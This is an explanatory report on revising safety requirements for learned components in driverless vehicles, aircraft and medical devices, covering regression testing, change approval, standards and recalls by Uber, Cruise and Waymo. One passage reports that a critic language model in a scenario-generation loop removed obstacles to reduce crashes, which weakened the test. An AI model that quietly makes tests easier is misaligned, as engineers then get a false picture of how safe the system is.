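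|---|---|
| Pairwise design | 53–57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65–68% |
| Combinations that most often caused other models to fail | 80% |

Testing only at maximum strength is not enough, either. Of the questions that passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, 11–14% failed at some other strength. This is partly because stronger disturbances can differ from weaker ones in more than strength. For example, a stronger typing error may fall on a different word.

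Pairwise designs did worst here because they spread the tests evenly, while the failures clustered in certain combinations. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and answered questions instead of driving, so the percentages may not apply to a stop-sign detector. The ranking still suggests that it is sensible to start with combinations that earlier models failed on, then add the extremes, and then use a pairwise design to cover combinations that nobody suspects.

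### Which old tests to rerun, rewrite or retire

For ordinary software, a team can often rerun only the tests that an edit could affect, by following the links between pieces of source code. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains why this fails for a retrained model. The source code hasn't changed, and the change in behaviour doesn't appear in any diagram of dependencies. For example, training on more foggy scenes can make a model worse at recognising signs in bright sun.

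Which tests to repeat therefore depends mostly on whether the model has changed:

| Change | What to do with the old tests |
|---|---|
| A limit changes, but the model stays the same. | Compare the stored outputs with the new limit. There is no need to run the model again. |
| The developers retrain the model. | Rerun all tests of the model, and the vehicle tests that depend on it. |
| The operational design domain (ODD) grows, for example to include snow. | Keep the old tests, and add snow both alone and in combination with the old conditions. |
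| The ODD shrinks, for example to exclude dense fog. | Rewrite the dense-fog tests so that they check the report of poor visibility. |
| Another component takes over a duty. | Retire the model's test for this duty, and write one for the other component. |

The dense-fog images are worth keeping because the car can still meet dense fog after the change, and only the correct response is different. Cheng and colleagues add that tests must cover the combined effect of successive changes. If one revision allows driving in snow and a later one raises the top speed, the team has to test driving in snow at the higher speed, even though that combination appears in neither revision.

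The team also has to find the requirements that have changed, which is difficult in documents of several hundred pages. Cheng and colleagues used language models to match the sections of two versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for car makers' development processes. Three models together found 79% of the matching sections. A simple check of word similarity then removed many wrong matches, and 87% of the remaining matches were correct. If the models miss a match, a revised requirement can look like a new one, and the test for the old version may stay in use.

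Rerunning everything takes a lot of work, so some researchers try to limit what an update can change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that without guarantees in advance, an updated model needs a complete re-evaluation before safety-critical use. Its method calculates a region around the model's current parameters in which the model provably keeps meeting a given specification, and pulls every update back into that region. The guarantee covers only that specification, and if the region is too small, the model can't learn to meet the new requirement.

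### Why the data that exposed a gap cannot prove the repair

Suppose a stop-sign detector misses 40 signs in fog. The developers add these 40 images to the training data, and the retrained model finds all 40 signs, but it may have memorised the images. When Bennaceur and colleagues retrained their pedestrian detector on images of children, they reported that collisions disappeared in the scenarios that had failed before. That result is little evidence of how the detector would perform with children in other scenarios.

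Keeping the 40 images out of training would not solve the problem. They are in the test because the old model failed on them, so almost any different model will look like an improvement. If two models each miss 5% of foggy signs, independently of each other, the second will find about 95% of the signs the first missed, although it is no better.

The images of foggy signs that the old model missed are still useful as a warning, because the repair has failed if the new model misses the same signs. If the new model finds them, the team still needs to test it on new images of foggy signs from other roads and other days, collected without regard to what either model gets right.

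Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. In five collections of prediction tasks, some of them medical, an automatic procedure chose the best of many candidate updates on a set of validation data and accepted it if it beat the current model on the same data. On separate data that the procedure had never used, 12.5–25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement or made the model worse. The share was 38–64% among updates that had seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, compared with 0–4% among those that had seemed to gain more than two points.

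Sunaryono proposes a stricter rule that needs no extra data. It splits the labelled data into three parts and uses each part once to test an update chosen on the other two. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This reduced false improvements to between 0 and 1.7% of accepted updates. The models were small classifiers such as boosted decision trees, so the rates for a camera network could be quite different.

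Fresh test data also become less reliable with reuse, because each time a team tests a model, looks at the result and tries again, the next model depends a little more on that test set. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) limits this effect by telling developers only whether a candidate passed, and by dividing the permitted chance of error among all possible sequences of decisions.

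A test set that is reused for ten rounds needs 194 cases without a failure instead of 59. The first model doesn't depend on any test result, but the second may depend on whether the first passed. There are therefore two possible second models, four possible third models, and 1,023 possible models in total over ten rounds. To keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5%, each possible model may have a chance of only 0.05/1,023, which requires 194 cases. Ten new test sets of 59 would require 590. But reuse works this way only if the developers never see which images failed, and engineers repairing a safety problem usually need to see them. A practical compromise is to keep one set of images for diagnosis and a locked set for the final decision.

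### Generating scenarios from safety analysis

Testing a whole vehicle requires scenarios that specify roads, traffic and movement, and these scenarios are slow to write by hand. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) generates them by crossing the conditions in the ODD with 21 driving behaviours. Each behaviour has pass and fail criteria, which also apply to the scenarios generated from it.

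*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single safety requirement written in formal logic. One example is a requirement for overtaking a bicycle. Its first half describes the situation, in which the car is behind the bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it. Its second half requires the car to keep a safe distance until it has passed. A simulation in which the car never overtakes cannot test this, so STADA works out the different ways the situation can arise, places the vehicles accordingly and gives them routes that should bring it about. Where a requirement mentions "A or B", the tool creates separate cases for A alone, B alone and both together.

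Saha and colleagues found that STADA covered more than twice as many relevant situations as the best method they compared it with, by the most detailed of three measures. It matched that method's coverage with a sixth of the simulations. Tests must reach relevant situations to find failures, but these figures don't show how many failures the tests find.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) starts from a full safety analysis that combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, STPA (the search for unsafe control actions) and a diagram of how a hazard turns into an accident or a recovery. The paper uses this analysis to generate 1,880 simulations of a car that has to swerve or brake at a T-junction, varying the speed, time to collision and level of grip. Swerving avoided a collision in 81% of cases and reduced the average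 impact speed from 18.9 km/h with braking alone to 9.0 km/h.

A systematic search like this can cover conditions that random tests rarely include. One intermediate response, between avoiding the collision and stopping, was relevant in only 1.9% of the possible conditions, so 50 random tests would include it about once on average. Arab and colleagues also report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and conditions, compared with 1% or less for traditional methods. But that coverage is measured against their own lists and the three quantities they chose to vary.

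Language models can write scenarios without a formal specification. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built such a system, which runs on a single laptop. It tests a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the requirements and descriptions of the robot and the room, and writes four scenarios.
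2. A second language model criticises them, and the first revises them.
3. A simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or misses more than a quarter of the tiles, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise it tries something different.

Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these generated scenarios with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs in one random set and 79.6% in the other, where every scenario had at least five obstacles. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the generated scenarios. In one of them, with a dense cluster of obstacles around the starting point, it had 144 collisions in 50 runs. Engineers can describe this cluster as a triggering condition and address it in the robot's training.

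The comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the language models. Their scenarios usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random scenarios varied both numbers. Random scenarios with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles might have been nearly as hard, and would make a fairer baseline. Some generated scenarios also contained more than 10 obstacles, which breaks the rules of the test, so failures in them may be spurious. The generated scenarios were also less varied, with obstacles mostly in regular patterns. Hodge and colleagues recommend using generated scenarios alongside random ones.

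The second language model sometimes undermined the purpose of the test. According to the description of a revised cluster scenario, the model removed obstacles near the start to reduce crashes. Collisions fell from 144 to 89, while the number of runs in which the robot ran out of time rose from two to 15. A critic told to make scenarios realistic and valid can easily make them less difficult too, so engineers should keep the original version of any scenario that caused failures.

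Engineers also need to know which requirement each scenario tests. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), a survey, found that tools relying entirely on language models produce no records linking requirements to tests. Hodge and colleagues partly address this by storing each scenario with its description and results, which lets engineers repeat a failure exactly. They leave retraining and retesting the robot to future work, so it is not yet known whether the scenarios lead to a safer robot.

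## Approving a change and tracing its effects

Somebody has to approve a change to a requirement and find out what else it affects, even when new data and tests show that the system meets the changed requirement. Engineers usually start with a change request, a numbered record of what they want to change, why, and in which version of the system. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 requires such a record, an analysis of the change's impact, and a decision by authorized people.

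### A change request for the shuttle

In the wet-leaf accident, the brakes worked only half as well as assumed, so the shuttle needed 30 m to stop and its 25 m detection distance was too short. The operators can respond the same day by lowering the top speed to 28 km/h while leaves are on the road. At that speed the shuttle stops in about 20 m on leaves, which restores the 5 m margin.

The town wants its old timetable back, so an engineer files a change request with this wording: "The component shall report any pedestrian in the path within half a second of that person coming within 35 m." The request also records the new braking figure, because other requirements may depend on the old one. It mentions the temporary speed limit so that nobody lifts the limit before the new version is in service.

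The team then does an impact analysis by following the trace links from the changed requirement down to the model, data and tests, and up to the safety case, the structured argument that the shuttle is safe enough. The team also follows the links from the braking figure to everything else that uses it.

| Item | Effect of the change | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Model requirement: find 99% of pedestrians 20 to 25 m ahead | Does not cover 35 m | Add a separate limit for 30 to 35 m |
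| Dataset requirement: people at 20 to 25 m | Has the same gap | Add people at 30 to 35 m |
| Labelling guide: skip people less than 40 pixels tall | A child of 1.1 m is 44 pixels tall at 25 m, but 31 at 35 m | Change the rule and relabel old images |
| Limit on lens blur | Assumes people at 25 m, who look 40% taller than at 35 m | Derive it again |
| False-alarm tests | The camera must watch a path 40% longer | Repeat them |
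| Test results at 20 to 25 m | Apply only to the old model | Repeat them after retraining |
| Speed limit of 20 km/h at dusk | Stopping distance on leaves is 11.7 m, not 8.6 m | Keep it, since the camera sees people at 15 m |
| Brake tests on dry roads | Correct, but no longer the worst case | Keep them and add tests on leaves |
| Safety case claim: "The shuttle stops 5 m short of a pedestrian" | False on leaves at 36 km/h | Withdraw it until there is new evidence |

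The labelling guide is the easiest item to miss, because it mentions neither 25 m nor the brakes. If the guide's rule stays, annotators will leave children at 35 m unlabelled. The model will learn to ignore them, and the tests will count it as a mistake if the model finds one. A model that misses every child under 1.4 m at that distance could then pass. The dusk limit is also easy to miss, because it depends on the braking figure and has no link to the 25 m requirement.

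Shahbeigi and colleagues published a trace table for their lane-keeping example, with a paragraph cited to justify each link. The table links the component requirement on position errors to all four model requirements, so a new limit on how long such errors may last would mean rechecking the requirements on accuracy, recall, precision and mean position error. The table also links the requirement on long runs without a detection to the limit on mean position error. However, the cited paragraph derives that limit from the position requirement alone, so a team that followed the link after changing the detection requirement would probably recheck a limit that had not changed. An unnecessary link only wastes time, but a missing link can leave a hazard in place. The table ends at the model requirements, so a team could not use it to find an affected labelling guide or test set.

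### Review, new evidence and release

The reviewers should include the shuttle's designers, the model's developers, a brake engineer and someone from outside the project. They first ask whether the change is worth making, since keeping the 28 km/h limit would be simpler. If they accept the change, they set the tests and pass criteria before the developers retrain the model, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results.

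Suppose the retrained model finds 99.3% of pedestrians at 30 to 35 m in dry weather, but only 97% in rain. At 20 to 25 m it still finds more than 99% in both conditions. The model's developers have no authority to lower the requirement from 99% to 97%, so they report the shortfall to the shuttle's designers. The designers decide to allow 36 km/h in dry weather, even on wet leaves, and to keep 28 km/h in rain. The shuttle must therefore recognise rain and slow down, and the team has to analyse and test this new requirement too.

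The safety case now needs two branches, one for each speed, with separate evidence for the detection distance and the brakes. The team also keeps the old safety case so that an investigator can later see what the engineers believed when they approved each version.

The approval applies to a particular combination of requirements, model, datasets, labelling guide and software. This matters most if something goes wrong after release. Suppose the team tries the new version on one shuttle, gets too many false alarms and reinstalls the old model. It must also restore the 28 km/h limit on leaves, because the old model has not passed any test at 35 m.

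### The rules for road vehicles

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, treats such changes as functional modifications and lists four kinds: modifying the system, restricting its function, handing over authority, and addressing foreseeable misuse. The 35 m requirement modifies the shuttle, and the 28 km/h limit restricts its function. Engineers then update the information behind the specification and design, and evaluate the result before anyone recommends release. The 2022 edition added a clause with a process for evaluating and resolving problems found in vehicles already in use.

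ISO/PAS 8800 contains more specific rules for the learned component. As Hawkins summarises them, developers refine the component's safety requirements using what they learn from development and testing. Each refined requirement has to trace to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a cause of the component's weaknesses. Developers also have to justify why the refined requirements are reasonable and keep them linked to the dataset requirements.

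Two situations call for a report to the developers of the encompassing system:

- The learned component does not fully meet its safety requirements.
- It meets them only in a limited part of its input space.

The second rule covers the shuttle's results in rain, and would also cover those of a stop-sign detector that works only up to a certain level of haze. Hawkins explains that the report should let the other engineers mitigate the weakness, so it has to describe the conditions that trigger it. For the shuttle, that means reporting that recall is 97% in rain at 30 to 35 m, because the designers can't identify those conditions from the overall recall of 98.6%.

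After a change, developers test the component on its own where possible, then test the complete AI system, and finally check in the vehicle that the allocated requirements hold. ISO's final draft of the document also contains clauses on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying a model, and on periodically re-evaluating the safety argument. An approval may therefore have to be reconsidered even if the team has changed nothing, for example because electric scooters have become common on the route.

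These documents are not laws, but many countries outside the United States apply UN Regulation No. 156, which requires a manufacturer to determine whether a software update affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval authority's agreement before releasing the update.

The 2024 edition of ISO/PAS 8800 is still current, although it is due for revision. ISO dropped a plan to replace it with a two-part document. In March 2026 it abandoned the proposed second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained the general requirements. The planned series on AI safety may eventually replace ISO/PAS 8800, but for now a team should record which edition it followed.

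### Feedback between the stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a free method from the University of York for building the safety case of a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Define the component's role and its allocated requirements.
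2. Turn these into model requirements.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that the developers have not used.
6. Integrate it into the system and test it there.

At any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a verification test that reveals conditions in which the model breaks its requirements. The team analyses these conditions, may change the robustness requirements in stage 2, and then collects more data in stage 3.

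The method also helps with impact analysis, because each document and dataset has a letter, and each of the 17 activities lists the letters it uses and produces. If the model requirements (H) change, the team can find the activities that use H and follow their outputs to the dataset requirements (L), the three datasets (N, O and P) and the trained model (V). This tracing is coarser than the shuttle's table, because H covers all the model requirements and the team can't tell from the letters which images a new distance limit affects.

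AMLAS gives no authority over the allocated requirements. The argument for the learned component is based on the assumption that the system's safety engineers got them right, and Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If the wet-leaf accident shows that the 25 m figure was wrong, the assumption is false and the work starts again at stage 1.

A change elsewhere in the system can also change what the learned component must do to be safe. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements for the learned component where a conventional component or a person provides a backup. If the town later removes the attendant from the shuttle, engineers have to derive the camera component's requirements again, even though the model hasn't changed.

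### Aviation

Aviation engineers call a requirement "derived" if it arises during design and does not come directly from a higher-level requirement. It has to be sent to the engineers who analysed the aircraft's hazards, because they have never seen it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* applies this rule to trained models. A company should document that it has passed on every derived requirement that arises from installing the model on its final hardware, including to the safety assessment.

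The taxiway sign detector studied by Pai illustrates why. It needs to find the sign in six of 12 images, which keeps the probability of overlooking a sign well below the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the aircraft's computer is slower than expected and can process only eight images in time, so the developers change the requirement to four of eight. The model still misses the sign in 10% of images, but if the misses are independent, the probability of overlooking a sign rises to 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the limit. A software engineer could easily regard the new requirement as a matter of timing.

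EASA also expects the company to feed test results back into the safety assessment twice, once for the trained model and once for the version on the final hardware, and to explain any difference between them. If the company adds data or changes the training settings because of poor results, the old test data may no longer be independent, and the company may need a new test set.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are still jointly writing the industry standard that would cover this work, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reports that a first ballot brought about 1,800 comments and that the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee missed that date, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting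 information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, and only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A retrained model would therefore need to qualify again, however little it had changed.

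Regulation is at an early stage too. EASA has proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal will link them to existing aviation rules, the agency told the trade publisher Halldale in *Navigating the Runway*.

### Medicine

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, uses the term risk control for a measure that reduces a risk or keeps it within limits. Manufacturers should prefer a safer design to a protective measure such as an alarm, and either one to a warning in the manual. They verify that each control is in place and works, and check whether it creates new risks. If experience with the device reveals a new hazard or a higher risk, they repeat the process.

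Suppose a program flags head scans with suspected bleeding so that a radiologist reads them first. It finds 90% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. The manufacturer lowers the threshold for a flag, and the program now finds 94% of bleeds but wrongly flags 10% of the other scans. If 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the change finds two more bleeds and adds about 48 false flags. The stronger control against missed bleeds therefore creates a new risk, because the extra false flags may make patients with other urgent conditions wait longer.

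In the United States, a manufacturer may need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a changed device. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the original device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new application for each. The plan has three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (FDA, 2024).

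FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current version of this guidance. Changes that a plan can cover include:

- better measured performance, such as finding more bleeds after retraining on more scans
- new sources of input, such as another manufacturer's scanner
- limited changes in use, such as a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

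The device has to keep its intended use, so a manufacturer could not use a plan to turn the program that sorts a radiologist's queue into one that sends patients home without a radiologist. Changes also have to pass the tests in the plan. If the plan allows retraining only while false flags stay at or below 5%, the manufacturer could release a new model that finds 94% of bleeds with 5% false flags, but not the version with the lower threshold, which exceeds that limit.

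Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission. For most devices, a change outside a plan usually requires one if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A requirement that responds to an unforeseen hazard will generally fall outside the plan, because nobody could have described it in advance. If hospitals discover that the program misses bleeds next to metal implants, the plan may let the manufacturer retrain the model on more such scans, but it would not normally cover a new function that withholds the result whenever metal is visible.

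### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Who may change a requirement | What triggers re-approval | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Component developers refine their own requirements. The vehicle's developers decide on allocated ones. | A functional modification leads to a new evaluation before release. National law decides whether an authority must agree. | The component, the complete AI system, and the allocated requirements in the vehicle |
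| AMLAS | The component's team changes model requirements. The system's safety engineers decide on allocated ones. | AMLAS has no approving authority. A finding that undermines the safety case reopens the stages concerned. | Everything that depends on the changed item |
| Aviation | The company seeking approval, which sends derived requirements to the safety assessment | A change to the certified design | The trained model and the version on the final hardware, with new test data if the old set is no longer independent |
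| Medicine (ISO 14971 and FDA) | The manufacturer | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The affected risk controls and, for planned changes, the tests in the plan |

In all four, the people who train the model may propose a weaker allocated requirement but cannot approve it alone. The four differ mainly in how much an outside authority sees. The FDA can review the method for a change years before the change is made, whereas the first edition of the aviation standard will not cover models that keep learning in operation.

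### Whether the documents explain how

Engineers often complain that these documents set out what to achieve but not how. Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that AMLAS gives only high-level guidance on specifying requirements for a learned component. Three of them, including Hawkins, also wrote the AMLAS guidance, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood it. ISO/PAS 8800 has drawn a similar complaint, that it requires traceability without offering a method for it.

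In the introduction to the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO replies that detailed requirements on the process or the product are "not possible" because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. ISO instead offers principles for a safety argument that each project has to construct for itself.

A standard has good reason not to prescribe a recall of 99% for every detector, since the right number depends on the speed, the brakes and the other sensors. It has less reason to be vague about changes, because the steps for recording a new braking figure, finding the requirements that use it and withdrawing old test results hardly depend on the type of model. A standard could include a worked trace table without setting any thresholds.

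Some of this help may come from two technical reports that ISO began work on in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists them as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. They could show teams how to do the work through information and examples, but technical reports don't set requirements.

### Whether slow approval deters improvements

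A manufacturer that has to wait months for each approval may combine its improvements into one large update, or leave a tolerably good model unchanged. The burden is greatest for smaller companies. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes concern that the cost of complying with EASA's proposals could slow development, particularly where resources are limited. EASA says consultation will help it balance strict assurance with flexibility. Consultation may improve the rules, but it doesn't shorten individual approvals.

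Change control plans move the review earlier, before any patient is waiting for the improvement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expects them to be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. But they help most with routine retraining and least with newly discovered hazards, where delay is likely to do the most harm.

A review is worth the wait if it prevents more harm than the delay allows. Suppose a change would prevent one injury every ten months and its review takes three months, so the delay allows 0.3 injuries on average. Suppose also that one change in 20 contains a hidden flaw that would injure ten people before anyone noticed, and that reviewers catch 80% of these flaws. The review then prevents an average of 0.05 × 10 × 0.8 = 0.4 injuries, more than the delay allows. If the review took five months, the delay would allow 0.5 injuries, more than the review would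 prevent.

These numbers are invented, but Sunaryono's experiments with small classifiers suggest that updates which only seem to be improvements are common enough to take seriously.

A temporary restriction can often make the choice easier. If the shuttle is limited to 28 km/h on wet leaves while the reviewers work, passengers lose a few minutes and pedestrians keep their safety margin. There are fewer such options in medicine, because switching off a program that finds most bleeds may endanger more patients than leaving it on with a warning about metal implants. A regulator therefore has more reason to speed up the review when the manufacturer cannot safely restrict the device in the meantime.

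## Requirements changed after accidents and recalls

Driving on public roads can expose gaps that analysis, testing and review missed. In the United States, two federal agencies hold most of the public record of these gaps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and often explains how the software worked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives a report whenever a manufacturer recalls vehicles over a safety defect. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, which the company may have installed before it files the report.

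### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit, and there was no crossing at that point. The operator supervising the car from behind the wheel was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) names the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

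The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 m away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Three design rules made these errors dangerous:

- **Tracking.** Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road.
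- **Goals.** The system expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary, and it gave pedestrians away from a crossing no explicit goal.
- **Braking.** If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, it only slowed gradually and sounded an alert.

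Uber had introduced the one-second wait because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason.

The tracking rule mattered more than the rule about pedestrians, which got much of the attention. Rappler quotes an NTSB statement that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, the system could still use a person's speed to predict that they would cross away from a crossing, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never did, so a new rule about pedestrians alone would not have helped.

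The braking delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 m from the woman, based on its recorded speeds. The system also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. If the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 37 km/h. Removing the delay could have made the crash less severe, but preventing it would have required predicting her path earlier.

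Uber changed all three rules. The system now kept an object's earlier positions after a reclassification, could predict a pedestrian crossing anywhere, and braked immediately, even if braking could only reduce the impact. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and put a second operator back in the car.

As evidence, Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked early enough to avoid her. The simulation repeats the event that exposed the gap, so it is a weak test of how the software would handle other people on other roads. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at up to 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with 72 km/h in Tempe. Tests on the loop were unlikely to reveal a return of the old false-alarm problem or any trouble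 the new braking rule might cause at higher speeds.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m, causing serious injuries.

The car was following a rule that is sensible after most collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the system performs a manoeuvre after a collision to minimise safety risks and disruption. Cruise described the defect, in words that NHTSA quotes, as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". It is unclear from this wording whether anyone had written down the desired response before the accident.

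The software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, so Cruise may have had an adequate rule for frontal impacts that the software did not apply. But a person, such as a cyclist who falls, can also end up under a car after a side impact. If the rule for side impacts did not include a check for this, the specification was incomplete, and even perfect classification would not have fixed it.

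The recall covered 950 cars. Cruise developed a software update and, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports, installed it in the test cars that still had human supervisors. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that cars without the update might have another collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have one such collision every two and a half months to two years.

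Road testing could hardly show that the update worked. Even at the higher estimated rate of one such collision per 10 million miles, cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Simulating collisions, or staging them with a dummy under the car, is more practical because a team can repeat the test as often as it needs to. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so the update was never used in large-scale driverless service.

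In an earlier recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise said that a March 2023 update would prevent a repeat of a collision involving wrong predictions about articulated vehicles. That claim may well be true, but it covered one scenario, and the pedestrian accident six months later involved a different one.

### Waymo's utility pole, gates and chains

Waymo recalled 672 self-driving cars in June 2024 after one of them hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over for a passenger. The software had given the pole a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do. The map also showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo raised the score for such poles and added the missing edges to its maps.

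In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 cars over low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already updated their software in late 2024. Some of these collisions happened before its earlier recall over a collision with a pole, so they don't show that the first repair failed. They suggest that the pole was one example of a wider weakness with thin, fixed objects. A requirement not to hit fixed objects, rather than just poles, would have covered gates and chains too, and called for tests with all three.

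### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow for such buses and then drive past them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the behaviour in unusual detail.

The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what others intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The rule had caused no known trouble of this kind until the new predictions triggered it.

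| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the new release widely. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 8 km/h for a school bus and then passes it, the first known event. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rising number of such events and find the cause. |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent update. |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars. |
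| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |

The update stops the cars from ranking the duty to clear the way above the duty to wait for a school bus. Waymo reported 12 related citations and no collisions. The report mentions only "successful validation" as evidence for the repair, without describing the tests or giving results.

The Austin school district in Texas recorded 19 incidents. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them happened after Waymo sent it a letter on 5 November with reassurances about software updates. Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may still have had the old software.

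According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The December recall had corrected how the car ranked two duties, but this time the hazard returned because a person gave the car wrong information. A further requirement might be that the car stays stopped until its own sensors also show that the signals are no longer active.

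In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the repair complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but incomplete, because police don't cite every violation and schools close for much of the summer. The record would be easier to judge if Waymo also published how many stopped buses its cars had met. About 3,000 independent encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses.

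### Floods and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. In response, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD) the same day. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that new weather controls and map changes keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

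The restriction covered 3,791 cars, and Waymo called it an interim remedy. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. The restriction depends on accurate forecasts and maps, because a car that encounters unexpected water may again slow down without stopping.

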